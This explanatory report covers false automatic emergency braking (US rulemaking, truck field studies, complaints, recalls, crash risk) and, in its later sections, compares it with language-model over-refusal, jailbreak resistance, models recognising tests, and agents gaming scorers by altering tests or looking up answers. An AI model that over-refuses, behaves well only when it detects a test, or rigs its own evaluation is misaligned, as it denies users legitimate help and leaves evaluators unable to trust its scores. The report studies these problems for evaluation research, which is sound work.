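After NHTSA rejected its petition, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation said in its *Statement on NHTSA's Rejection of Automatic Emergency Braking Petition* (2024) that the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". It had already written to Donald Trump, then president-elect, asking his administration to reopen the rule.

On 17 January 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) asked a federal appeals court in Washington to review the rule. The Alliance called the rule "practically impossible with available technology", Claims Journal (2025) reported. Three days later the new administration told agencies to consider postponing rules that had not yet taken effect. NHTSA delayed the effective date of its November amendments to 20 March 2025 but left the 2029 deadline for carmakers unchanged.

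The Department of Transportation, which includes NHTSA, asked the court on 24 February 2025 to put the case on hold while the department reviewed the rule. The Alliance did not object, and the court agreed four days later. On 23 March 2026, the department told the court that it was preparing to amend the rule and give large carmakers two more years. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the case was still on hold in April 2026.

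Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that in July the department listed changes to the deadline and the test requirements among its plans, and classed these changes as deregulatory.

NHTSA's proposal, published on 24 November 2026, would give large makers until September 2031 to comply and small-volume makers until September 2032. It would also clarify how far the test speed may vary and add a procedure for checking that a car warns its driver when AEB stops working properly. The announced changes do not include repeat runs or permission for low-speed contact, but NHTSA asked for comments on whether the rule is practicable, which could reopen both questions. The 2029 deadline remains in force unless NHTSA adopts the proposal.

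In its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of consumer, medical and insurance organisations, called the delay unnecessary and urged NHTSA not to weaken the requirements. It pointed out that about 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB, but that is weak evidence of how many could pass these tests. NHTSA's preliminary results for 2025 models are more relevant. Those cars had trouble at high speed and in poor light, which gives some support to the carmakers' view that the tests are hard to pass.

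They don't show that passing would lead to more false activations. NHTSA has asked for data on that too, and on the dangers of unexpected braking. Comments are open for 60 days after the proposal appears in the Federal Register. The most useful reply would compare the rate of false braking on ordinary roads in cars that pass or nearly pass the tests with the rate in other cars.

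## How often cars brake without cause, and what harm follows

To compare how often different cars brake without cause, we have to decide which activations were false. This is hard because once a car has slowed down, nobody can see whether it would have hit something otherwise. If the driver also braked or swerved, the recording shows the combined result of the car's and the driver's actions.

Test engineers often watch the recordings to judge whether the car had reason to brake, but two engineers can disagree about the same scene. They may also approve of braking that had the wrong cause, for example if the car braked for an object that wasn't there while a cyclist happened to be nearby.

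### Replaying the moment without the brakes

Betschinske and Peters, of the Technical University of Darmstadt, replaced this judgment with a rule. They tried it on the simplified system and the drone recordings described earlier. The software could not slow the recorded cars, so it only marked the moments when it would have braked. For each moment, they compared the predicted collision with what happened next.

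The check for false activations starts with the path the car actually drove. It calculates how far the car would have travelled along that path if its acceleration had stayed the same from the moment the software predicted the collision. This removes any later braking and represents a driver who hasn't noticed the danger. Other road users move as they did in the recording. The activation counts as true if the car's outline touches the object's outline within the prediction period, which is at most five seconds, and as false otherwise.

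The rule also counts an activation as false if the two outlines overlap in the recording itself and nobody has documented a crash, because the recorded positions are then probably wrong.

Suppose a car travelling at a steady 36 km/h is 10 metres behind one that has slowed to 11 km/h to turn off. The gap is closing at about 7 metres a second, so the time to collision is 1.4 seconds and the system would brake. In the recording, the driver behind eases off and the front car leaves the lane after 1.2 seconds. If the driver had kept a steady speed, the car would have closed 8.4 of the 10 metres by then, so the activation counts as false. It would count as true if the front car had taken 1.5 seconds to leave, because at that steady speed the two cars would have touched.

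Betschinske and Peters wanted any mistakes to make a system look worse, so that nobody could pass off a false activation as a true one. Their assumptions mostly do this. If a driver swerves around a pedestrian at the last moment, or the pedestrian jumps back because the car is coming, the recording includes that movement, so the rule finds no collision and counts the braking as false. This suits a carmaker that has to prove its system is safe, but it can overstate how often a system brakes without cause.

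The software called for braking 358 times. The researchers excluded 108 of these because the recording ended too early and 46 because of possible errors in the data or its labels. Of the remaining 204, 36 were true under the rule and 168, or 82%, were false. That percentage does not apply to cars on sale, because the system was deliberately simple and most of the events came from intersections and roundabouts.

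Three people with a background in automotive engineering also rated each replay on a five-point scale. All three gave the same overall answer in 73% of cases. On average, their ratings differed from the rule's by 0.31 points and from each other's by 0.40. The raters saw only outlines from above, so some of their disagreement may come from what they couldn't see, such as where a driver was looking.

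The researchers then showed the viewers how the rule had classified each activation. At least one viewer was neutral or disagreed about 15 of the 168 false activations, all of which involved passing close to someone or something, and about 21 of the 36 true ones. In 18 of those 21, braking slightly harder or accelerating slightly less would have prevented the collision. Such an activation counts as true because the rule assumes that the driver does nothing, but a driver who is gently slowing behind another car would probably consider it needless.

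The rule therefore identifies false activations more convincingly than true ones. Betschinske and Peters advise using it alongside human viewers for now, and suggest also measuring how hard the car would have had to brake.

### Nine false activations in 150 trucks

Between 2013 and 2015, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute fitted cameras and recorders to 150 heavy trucks from seven American companies, whose drivers followed their normal routes. Each truck had one of two radar-based crash avoidance systems, which the researchers call A and B. In *Using Naturalistic Data to Evaluate Heavy Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems Performance*, Svenson, Grove and colleagues report 264 activations of automatic emergency braking (AEB), and researchers reviewed every one.

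They classed an activation as false only if the system had reacted to the wrong thing, such as a sign or a vehicle in another lane. If the system had reacted to a real vehicle ahead but the driver did not yet need to act, they called the activation "advisory".

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| AEB activations | 234 | 30 |
| Driver had to react at once | 31% | 60% |
| Advisory | 68% | 13% |
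| False | 0.4% | 27% |
| All activations per 1,000 hours | 6 | 3 |
| False activations per 1,000 hours | 0.03 | 0.8 |
| False and advisory activations per 1,000 hours | 4.1 | 1.2 |

The last two rows are calculated from the study's percentages and hourly rates. System B had eight false activations and system A had one, but in many of the advisory cases there may also have been no imminent collision. If all the advisory cases count as false, A's trucks braked without need more than three times as often as B's. A lower threshold for braking in system A would produce this pattern, though the two groups also had different drivers and roads.

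The study doesn't classify every advisory activation as a mistake. It describes the appropriateness of an activation as subjective and notes that a milder alert might have been more useful in these cases. Any ranking of the two systems therefore depends on which activations are counted as mistakes, and it also rests on few events.

The trucks had about one strictly false activation per 430,000 to 540,000 km, based on nine in total. The range is wide because the sources give different totals for the distance driven, from 2.4 million miles in one part of Svenson and colleagues' paper to over 3 million in the full report. Even 430,000 km overstates the distance between false activations, because the equipment recorded AEB activations properly on only 118 of the trucks. The hourly rates cover only those trucks, so they avoid this problem. System B had one false activation per 1,250 hours, or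 about 18 weeks of driving at the 70-hour duty limit.

The false braking was also brief. Grove, Atwood and colleagues (2016), in *Field Study of Heavy-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems*, found that system B's false braking lasted an average of 0.29 seconds at 0.15 g, which slows a truck by about 1.5 km/h. System A's single false activation lasted 0.1 seconds and did not slow the truck.

These low rates depended on the trucks braking automatically only for moving vehicles. For stationary objects they could only sound an alert, a restriction that newer systems don't have. In a sample of 454 of these alerts, 97 to 98% were false, often triggered by bridges, overhead signs or guard rails on bends. System A gave such an alert about once every four hours, so the trucks would have been almost undriveable if it had braked each time.

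Grove and colleagues suggested adding overhead objects and bends to test procedures. FMVSS 127, issued eight years later, tests neither.

The carmakers that opposed FMVSS 127 gave NHTSA no count of needless braking in their own fleets. A survey of owners would at least include people with no complaints, but owners would use their own definitions of needless braking, and many would forget a short jolt.

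### Why complaints are not a rate

Most public data on false braking come from complaints. A complaint count cannot give a rate because it includes neither the number of false activations nor the distance driven. One complaint may describe a single event or dozens, and most drivers who experience false braking never report it.

The table compares six groups of vehicles that NHTSA has investigated or the maker has recalled. Two NHTSA documents share the title *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*; one (2024) covers the Volkswagen Atlas, and the other covers the Honda Insight and Passport. The Tesla figures concern cruise control.

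| Vehicles | Number | Reports | Reports per 1,000 vehicles | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | 695,000 | 25,900 | 37 | 0 |
| Volkswagen Atlas | 156,376 | 264 | 1.7 | 2 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 | 1.6 | 3 |
| Freightliner and Western Star trucks | 250,000 | 347 | 1.4 | 24 |
| Honda Accord and CR-V | About 3 million | 2,876 | 1.0 | 47 |
| Recalled Hyundais | 421,078 | 376 | 0.9 | 4 |

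Tesla has by far the most reports per vehicle and no crashes. Almost all of its reports came from the company's own records, and only 1,182 came from complaints to NHTSA. A maker that often hears from its customers and keeps their reports will look worse than one that doesn't. The trucks have a modest number of reports but the highest share involving a crash, at 7%. False braking may be more dangerous in a truck, or trucking companies may not bother to report a brief jolt.

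Publicity also affects the number of complaints. Complaints to NHTSA about the Teslas rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 by 16 February 2022, when the agency opened its inquiry. NHTSA noted that complaints coincided with a recall, the opening of the inquiry and press coverage.

Carrier Management (2024) reports 2,876 consumer complaints about the Accord and CR-V, but NHTSA says it had received 1,294. The larger figure appears to combine reports from owners, Honda and other sources, counting each vehicle once.

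Complaints are more useful for comparing similar cars, since their owners probably report problems about equally often. NHTSA compared the Atlas with other Volkswagens and found that the 2019 model had the highest rate of reports, while the 2018 model was about average, so it continued investigating only the 2019 model. The difference in rates is good evidence that the two model years differed in some way, but it doesn't show how often either one brakes without cause.

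### The Tesla and Honda inquiries

NHTSA closed the Tesla inquiry on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action, and announced the closure on 2 July. In a typical complaint, a car lost 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) in one to three seconds on a fast road, with nothing ahead in its lane. These decelerations range from gentle slowing to full emergency braking. Many drivers reported sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely.

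Some of the complaint data were consistent with Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla changed the relevant software in February and March 2022. NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026.

NHTSA said it closed the inquiry partly because of the "low demonstrated hazard to drivers." It had found no collisions, and the cars had stayed in their lanes and far enough ahead of the vehicles behind them to avoid one. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) also mentions a large drop in incidents. NHTSA added that closing the inquiry did not rule out a defect.

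The decision provides little evidence about AEB, since the fault was not in AEB. But it shows that tens of thousands of reports of needless braking can accumulate without a known crash, at least when the car doesn't stop and the driver can override the braking.

The Honda inquiry concerns AEB, which Honda calls the Collision Mitigation Braking System. NHTSA opened the inquiry in February 2022 and upgraded it in April 2024 to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can demand a recall. The analysis covers about 3 million Accords and CR-Vs. Of the 1,294 complaints NHTSA had received directly, 31 alleged a crash and 50 alleged an injury.

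Honda told the agency that some customers may not have understood the system and its limitations. Volkswagen said much the same about the Atlas. Many owners of both makes said that dealers couldn't reproduce the braking or told them it was normal. An owner and a dealer can agree about what the car did but disagree about whether it was a fault, because the owner judges it by what a driver expects and the dealer by how the system is meant to work.

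NHTSA sent Honda a further request for information in July 2024 (*Information Request ID EA24002-01*). It does not appear to have closed the inquiry or obtained a recall since then.

On 24 July 2026, Honda announced new software for the 2018 to 2020 Accord and the 2017 to 2019 CR-V. American Honda told dealers in *Product Update* (2026) that "software programming issues" could cause unexpected deceleration. A week later, it replaced this explanation with one saying the update would "enhance driver experience" by changing when or how much the car slows. The update also covered cruise control and the system that keeps a car on the road. Honda called it a product update, not a recall, and it does not cover all the model years under investigation.

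The update covers the same models and years as a class action of more than 100,000 drivers that went to trial four months earlier. Honda's lawyer argued that the system, though not "perfect", was not defective by industry standards, according to Law360's *Kathleen A. Cadena et al v. American Honda Motor Co., Inc*.

On 31 March 2026 the jury in a class action against Honda rejected the drivers' contract claims but could not agree on a claim under California consumer law (Daily Journal's *Jury delivers partial verdict for Honda in braking defect class action* (2026)). The Miami Herald's headline, *Honda Wins 8-Year Phantom Braking Lawsuit Covering CR-V and Accord*, therefore overstates the result. The jury was deciding whether Honda had broken its promises to buyers, so we can't infer from the verdict how often the cars brake without cause.

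### Recalls, and whether anyone blamed a test

Toyota, Subaru, Ford, Honda and GM have all recalled vehicles in the United States because AEB could activate unexpectedly, according to Hrishikesh S (2024) of S&P Global Mobility. The causes can have little to do with the threshold for braking. Tesla recalled 11,704 cars in 2021 after a software update for drivers testing its Full Self-Driving system. A communication error between two computer chips could make those cars warn or brake unnecessarily, and Tesla corrected the software within days.

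Hyundai's 2026 recall is closer to the problem of oversensitivity, but the company did not link its conservative tuning to a test. NHTSA did not suggest such a link in its published findings on the Teslas, the Atlas or the Freightliner trucks, and Honda did not mention a test in its notices to dealers.

This is only weak evidence that test scores played no part. A defect investigation has to establish what a vehicle does and how dangerous that is, and NHTSA can order a recall without knowing why engineers chose a particular threshold. To learn their reasons, an investigator would need the maker's development records, which might show, for instance, that a team lowered the threshold after a failed track run, and what the team knew at the time about false activations.

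### Crashes from behind

The most direct danger of a false activation is that the vehicle behind hits the car. The risk depends mainly on how much speed the car loses. If the driver behind brakes in the same way but starts later, the gap shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by the delay. The figures below are based on an assumed delay of 1.5 seconds.

| Braking | Speed lost | Reduction in the gap |
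|---|---|---|
| Average false activation in truck system B | 1.5 km/h | 0.6 m |
| Usual false activation in Freightliners, according to their maker | 8 km/h | 3.4 m |
| Typical Tesla complaint | 16 to 32 km/h | 7 to 13 m |
| Full stop from 100 km/h | 100 km/h | 42 m |

At 100 km/h, a driver who follows 1.74 seconds behind, the median that Mobileye cited, has a gap of 48 metres. That is just enough for a full stop. A driver half a second behind has 14 metres, which is barely enough for the worst of the typical Tesla complaints. These estimates fit NHTSA's finding of no Tesla collisions. They also suggest that a carmaker that can't prevent false activations can still make them much less dangerous by ending them quickly.

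A distracted driver or a heavily loaded lorry needs more room to stop. According to NHTSA, Daimler, which makes the Freightliners, said the vast majority of false activations were very short and reduced speed by about 5 mph. But some of the reports involved a crash, and one involved a death. Daimler's description may be accurate for most events, with the harm coming from a few long ones.

In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of IIHS published the best-known comparison of cars with and without AEB. She used police-reported crashes in 22 American states from 2010 to 2014. For most systems, she compared cars bought with the optional equipment to cars of the same models bought without it, and allowed for other influences on crash risk.

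Cars with both a collision warning and AEB were hit from behind 20% more often than cars with neither, but they hit the vehicle ahead 50% less often. Cars with only a warning were hit from behind 13% less often than cars with neither. Volvos with an early low-speed version of AEB were hit from behind 12% less often than similar cars of other makes.

The 20% increase is a reason to take the carmakers' warning about rear-end collisions seriously, but it can't be attributed to false activations. A car that correctly stops for a queue may also surprise the driver behind, and police reports don't usually show whether AEB had activated. People who buy optional safety equipment may drive in heavier traffic. The cars are also old now, so their systems may have braked more abruptly or less often than current ones.

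The fall for cars with only a warning suggests that early notice may let drivers slow more gently. It could also reflect differences between buyers that the analysis did not account for. If so, those differences also affect the 20% figure.

Another way to estimate the danger is to divide crashes by false activations, but an estimate based on complaints is very uncertain. The Accord and CR-V had 47 reported crashes among 2,876 reports, or one in 61. People are more likely to report a crash than a jolt, so the crash rate per activation is probably much lower. If every crash was reported, but only one in ten affected owners filed a report and each affected owner had five false activations, then about one activation in 3,000 led to a crash. If half of them filed a report and each had two false activations, the rate was one in 245.

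In the earlier example, the careful car A and car B, which brakes readily, would be equally safe if one false activation in 950 caused a crash. The Honda reports are consistent with either car being safer.

Software updates offer a better way to measure the harm. Hyundai's recall changes when a car brakes for the vehicle in front, while the car and its owner stay the same. If other drivers run into repaired cars less often than into cars still awaiting repair, and the repaired cars don't hit more vehicles ahead, the difference would be a fair estimate of the harm the old timing caused. Owners who get the repair quickly may be more careful drivers, so a researcher should compare each group's crash rates before and after the repairs.

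### Trust, and the off switch

Most of the evidence on whether false activations lead drivers to ignore AEB or switch it off is about warnings. Warnings are far more common than braking, and a driver can disregard them.

Nearly every alert about a stationary object in the Virginia Tech study was false, which gave drivers reason to lose trust in the systems. Svenson and colleagues report that fleet managers worried about this loss of trust, because the systems only help if drivers trust and use them, but the managers still said they would recommend the technology. The time drivers took to brake did not change meaningfully over the study. It averaged 0.52 seconds after an AEB activation and 0.85 seconds after an alert of an imminent impact.

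That result is less reassuring than it seems. The researchers measured reaction times only when a driver reacted, so a driver who had learned to ignore alerts would not have raised the average. In dangerous situations, drivers were nearly always watching the road already, and may have braked because of what they saw rather than because of the alert. The average driver also took part for only about four months.

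In 2009, Christopher Wickens and colleagues found a similar result among air traffic controllers. Of 495 alerts that two aircraft were on conflicting paths, 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts did not ignore more of the true ones or respond to them more slowly. Like the truck drivers, they were professionals who could usually see the conflict for themselves. A distracted driver, who needs AEB most, can't check an alert this way before deciding whether to trust it.

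Drivers may also remain distrustful after a fault has been fixed. FMCSA (2020), the US truck safety agency, said that false activations in early systems may affect how drivers see current ones. The concern is reasonable, but the agency presents it only as a possibility.

Drivers switch off systems that annoy them. In 2018, Ian Reagan and colleagues at IIHS reported on cars brought to dealers for servicing. Systems that warn of or correct a drift out of the lane were on in only 51% of the cars that had them, compared with 93% for systems that warn of or brake for a crash ahead.

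If false braking were leading many owners to switch AEB off, fewer than 93% should have had it on. The researchers could not tell why the other 7% had switched it off. Some cars turn AEB back on at every start, so the 93% may include owners who would rather have left it off.

An average across many models can also hide a problem in one of them. Some owners in the Honda case said they had stopped driving their cars, although the Miami Herald points out that they could have turned the system off with a button. These owners were suing the company, so their accounts don't show how common such a reaction is. A researcher could find out by comparing the settings of cars from models with many complaints with those of similar models that have few.

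Drivers who leave the system on may instead get used to overriding it. The Tesla owners usually responded to needless braking by pressing the accelerator, and in many cars, pressing it hard enough also cancels AEB. A driver who has done this many times might do it again when someone really is in the road. No one seems to have tested this, but it could be done safely in a driving simulator.

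## Language models that pass safety tests by refusing too much

Tests of language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can have the same flaw as a braking test that puts a dummy in the car's path on every run. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. Suppose a tester sends a model 1,000 harmful requests and counts the refusals. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score, just as a car that brakes for everything never hits the dummy.

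Nobody would release a chatbot that refuses everything, but chatbots commonly refuse some harmless requests, usually because the requests resemble harmful ones. Researchers call this over-refusal. A model may refuse to tell a new programmer how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program, because of the word "kill". *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) gives the example of a model that won't explain how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty.

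Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, and model B refuses 99% and 10%. Model B scores higher on a test that contains only harmful requests. Over a million real requests, it refuses 40 more harmful ones than model A, but also about 90,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 2,250 for each extra harmful one. Those extra refusals might be worth it to keep people from making a deadly virus, but not to keep them from picking a bicycle lock.

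### From XSTest to the tests of 2026

Paul Röttger and colleagues built the best-known early test of over-refusal, *XSTest* (2023). They wrote 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones that resemble them. A model does well only if it answers the first group and refuses the second. With Meta's original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 22%. It dismissed a question about how to blow up a balloon as not meaningful.

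Röttger and colleagues attributed such refusals to "lexical overfitting", in which the models reacted to certain words and phrases rather than to the meaning of the question. A car that has learned to recognise one steel plate, rather than flat objects in general, would have a similar weakness.

In 2024, Justin Cui and colleagues released a much larger test, OR-Bench. They used a language model to turn harmful requests into harmless ones that still sounded alarming, then used other models to check the results. This gave them about 80,000 harmless prompts, including a hard set of about 1,000 that leading models often refused. They added 600 harmful prompts so that a model could not score well just by answering everything.

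The models that refused more of OR-Bench's harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. The rank correlation was nearly 0.9, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On the detection curve described earlier, the models differed much more in their thresholds for refusing than in how well they told harmful requests from harmless ones. Ranking them on harmful prompts alone would therefore have mostly measured how readily they refused. Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for cars.

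Models have since become much better at the older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports how six models responded to the main public sets of prompts. Depending on the model, they refused 0.4 to 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, but 15.2 to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts designed to provoke refusals. They refused 59.7 to 98.4% of the prompts in harmful sets.

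Developers may have trained their models on XSTest's questions or on similar ones, which would explain part of the gap between the two harmless sets. FalseReject is also harder by design, so a refusal rate of 45% on it doesn't mean that a model refuses nearly half of what ordinary users ask.

Over-refusal is also common in models that take sound as input. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested such models with queries that seem harmful but aren't. Google's Gemini 2.5 refused 66.2% of them on average, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8%. Every model refused less often when the researchers added a written description of the background, which seems to have helped the way a better sensor helps a car.

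### Deciding what counts as a refusal

Counting refusals is harder than telling whether a car touched a dummy. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) describes searching each reply for stock phrases such as "I cannot", which misses refusals worded in other ways. The paper also reports trying Llama Guard 3, a program that labels text as safe or unsafe, which usually gave lower over-refusal rates for the models of interest. A needless refusal is safe text, so a program that looks only for unsafe text will not flag it.

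OR-Bench's method uses a language model to judge replies. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) describes three categories: direct answers, direct refusals, and indirect refusals, which suggest alternatives without answering the question. The study counts both kinds of refusal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) sets out a five-level scale, from a full answer to a reply that scolds the user or ends the conversation. At level 2, the model may leave out key details or offer a safe alternative. OR-Bench's judge might classify such a reply as a refusal, while a search for stock phrases might not flag it.

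The refusal rate also depends on whether testers count requests blocked by other parts of the system. Many companies run a classifier, a separate program that can block a request before the model finishes replying, and another filter may check the finished reply. In the *Door-in-the-Face* tests, a classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts in OR-Bench's hard set before Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 could answer, and the model itself refused another 6.2%, for a total of 23.6%. A tester who discarded the blocked prompts as technical errors would report 7.5%, because the model's refusals would be divided by a smaller number of prompts.

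### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

When AI developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card that describes the model's tests and safeguards. The table draws on OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and on Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

| Model | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | Broke OpenAI's content rules in 0.3% to 23.5% of difficult cases, depending on the subject | No rate given beside these scores |
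| GPT-6 Astra | As safe as GPT-5.6 Sol, or safer | Less likely to refuse than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | High rate of harmless replies | Among the lowest over-refusal rates of recent models |
| Claude Sonnet 5, cybersecurity tests in a coding tool | Refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 | Refuses more harmless requests than Sonnet 4.6 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored best on non-violent crime and worst on gore. The score depends only on whether a reply contains disallowed material, so a model that refused every request would presumably get a perfect score in all eight subjects. Reports of these scores should therefore include a measure of over-refusal.

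We can't tell from the table which laboratory's model strikes the better balance, because each laboratory used its own prompts and rules. OpenAI built its difficult cases from conversations its earlier models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. It also warns against comparing scores from different cards, since its policies and graders change. Its tests leave out the classifiers that real users encounter. A better basis for comparison is outside tests that give every model the same prompts, like those in *Door-in-the-Face*.

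Leaving classifiers out of a test can greatly change the measured refusal rate. Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for Claude Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI found a refusal rate of nearly 100% when it gave Fable 5 biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the rate was about 35%, partly because the system flagged ordinary science questions and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

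The findings don't contradict each other, because they cover different subjects and different parts of the system.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic reduced Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to limit false positives, while still blocking areas such as virology and toxicology. In its card for the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic said that it had chosen a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the model was more capable. It said the model's classifiers would still block some harmless uses, less often than Fable 5's had at launch but more often than Opus 5's.

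According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI also recently changed the threshold at which GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol refuse high-risk requests, after finding that the models had become easier to trick. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one such weakness in an early variant, which rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening when the classifiers were switched off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request in the test.

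The model is right to refuse those requests, but the refusals alone can't show whether it got better at recognising harmful requests or became more likely to refuse any question about biology. To find out, a tester would have to include harmless biology questions.

### Giving the safe part of an answer

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it changed how it trained models to handle risky requests. Earlier models learned to judge whether a request was harmful and then either answer it or refuse. This works badly for questions whose answers have both good and bad uses. Someone who asks how a type of computer attack works may be a student, a network administrator or a thief, and the wording rarely reveals which.

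OpenAI's newer method, safe completion, judges the model's reply instead of the person's intent. Training penalises replies that break the safety rules, more heavily for serious breaches, and rewards replies within the rules for being helpful. A refusal can earn some of this reward by giving a reason and suggesting an alternative. If asked about the computer attack, the model might describe the principle and the usual defences but leave out working code.

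Giving a partial answer instead of refusing is similar to the proposal in *Vision Zero* that cars should brake early but gently. When a request is harmless, a partial answer is less of a problem for the user than a refusal, so the developer can make the model cautious more often.

OpenAI compared GPT-5 with an older model and also ran controlled experiments on the training method. It reported that safe completion made models both safer and more helpful, especially on questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and that the remaining failures were less serious. The controlled experiments are better evidence because GPT-5 differed from the older model in many other ways. If safety and helpfulness both improved, OpenAI did more than change the threshold for refusing, which would have improved one at the expense of the other.

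However, OpenAI also wrote the rules and designed the grading. The new method also changes what a refusal count means. Suppose a model used to refuse a tenth of harmless chemistry questions and now gives vague answers to them. A search for stock refusal phrases would no longer find any over-refusal, although the people asking might be hardly better off. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra makes fewer needless refusals and adds fewer excessive or judgmental caveats. Counting caveats helps, but it would miss vague answers that contain none.

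OpenAI calls Astra's results a "Pareto improvement", meaning that at least one measure improved and neither got worse. In Anthropic's cybersecurity results, Sonnet 5 refused more malicious requests but also more harmless ones. A lower threshold for refusing would produce this result, but so could a mixture of changes.

Even when training has improved a model, safeguards outside it can make the system block more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. OpenAI said that its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. It acknowledged that this could inconvenience harmless users and let them retry a blocked request on a less capable model. Safe completion has probably improved the trade-off, but OpenAI has deliberately accepted more needless blocking where it considers the danger greatest.

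Developers can also set different thresholds for different users. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more readily when a user has been flagged as high-risk. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered under two names. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply to use Mythos. Euro NCAP similarly lets a car react later when the driver is attentive. A single refusal rate or braking rate can't describe how these systems treat everyone.

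### Where the comparison with braking breaks down

A needless refusal seldom injures anyone, because the user can reword the question, try another chatbot or look elsewhere. A driver whose car brakes hard on a motorway may have no time to react. A refusal can be dangerous when someone needs a quick answer, for example about an overdose, but most waste only a few minutes. A developer can therefore reasonably accept far more needless refusals for each harm prevented than a carmaker can accept needless stops.

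People who want forbidden help from a chatbot also adapt to its defenses, using prompts known as jailbreaks, whereas pedestrians don't study a car's software and then cross the road in the way most likely to defeat it. OpenAI reports that in its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's card, the company generated such prompts specifically to defeat earlier models, so their lower scores were to be expected.

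Even at 91.5%, a persistent attacker could still succeed. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker can learn from each refusal, and the company may notice and block the account. For this reason, OpenAI also runs tests in which a model passes only if it withstands a series of attacks. Unlike carmakers, developers have to consider repeated attacks, which gives them a reason to set a low threshold for refusal.

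Developers can also train a model on a test's questions. A carmaker that tunes its software to the steel plate still has to make a physical car respond correctly, but XSTest is only 450 short text prompts, so a model could learn the right response to each one without getting better at judging other requests. Developers create a subtler problem when they use the test's judge in training. In *Competing Rewards*, the model earns part of its reward on harmless prompts by avoiding what GPT-5-mini, another language model, classifies as a refusal. It may learn to be helpful, or to withhold answers in ways the judge doesn't detect.

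Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* contrasts AI testing with car safety research, where a test crash gives a fairly good indication of what would happen in a real one. An AI system that can tell when it is being tested might behave well only then, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars did, even if no engineer programmed it to. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. Adding harmless requests to a test wouldn't solve this problem, because a model that recognises the test could answer those correctly too.

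### Agents that exploit the scorer

In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described a different fault involving agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by running programs or searching the internet. An agent may find a way to get a high score without doing the task.

NIST gives several examples from other organisations. The research group METR saw models alter the tests or scoring code, or find an existing answer used to check their work. Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, found some models looking up benchmark answers online. When it blocked the website that hosted many of the benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%. In SWE-bench Verified, where agents must fix faults in real software, some agents found information about later versions in the project's history.

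NIST counts these as cheating if they stop the test from measuring what the evaluator intended, even if the model broke no explicit rule. It does so because the score no longer indicates how the model would do on other work. Cheating also penalises models that do the task as intended.

Over-refusal differs from cases where an agent alters the scoring code, which makes the score false. An over-refusing model's score is accurate for the requests tested, because the model did refuse the harmful ones, but the tester failed to include any harmless ones. In a braking test, the equivalent of altering the scoring code would be a car that changed the laboratory's record of its speed, which a false-activation test would not detect.

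Evaluators need other methods for this, such as preventing the agent from accessing the scoring code. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic also created versions of common benchmarks that a model could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. Improving models' capabilities may therefore make this fault worse, whereas over-refusal can decrease as models get better at judging requests.

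### Whether better tests can solve the problem

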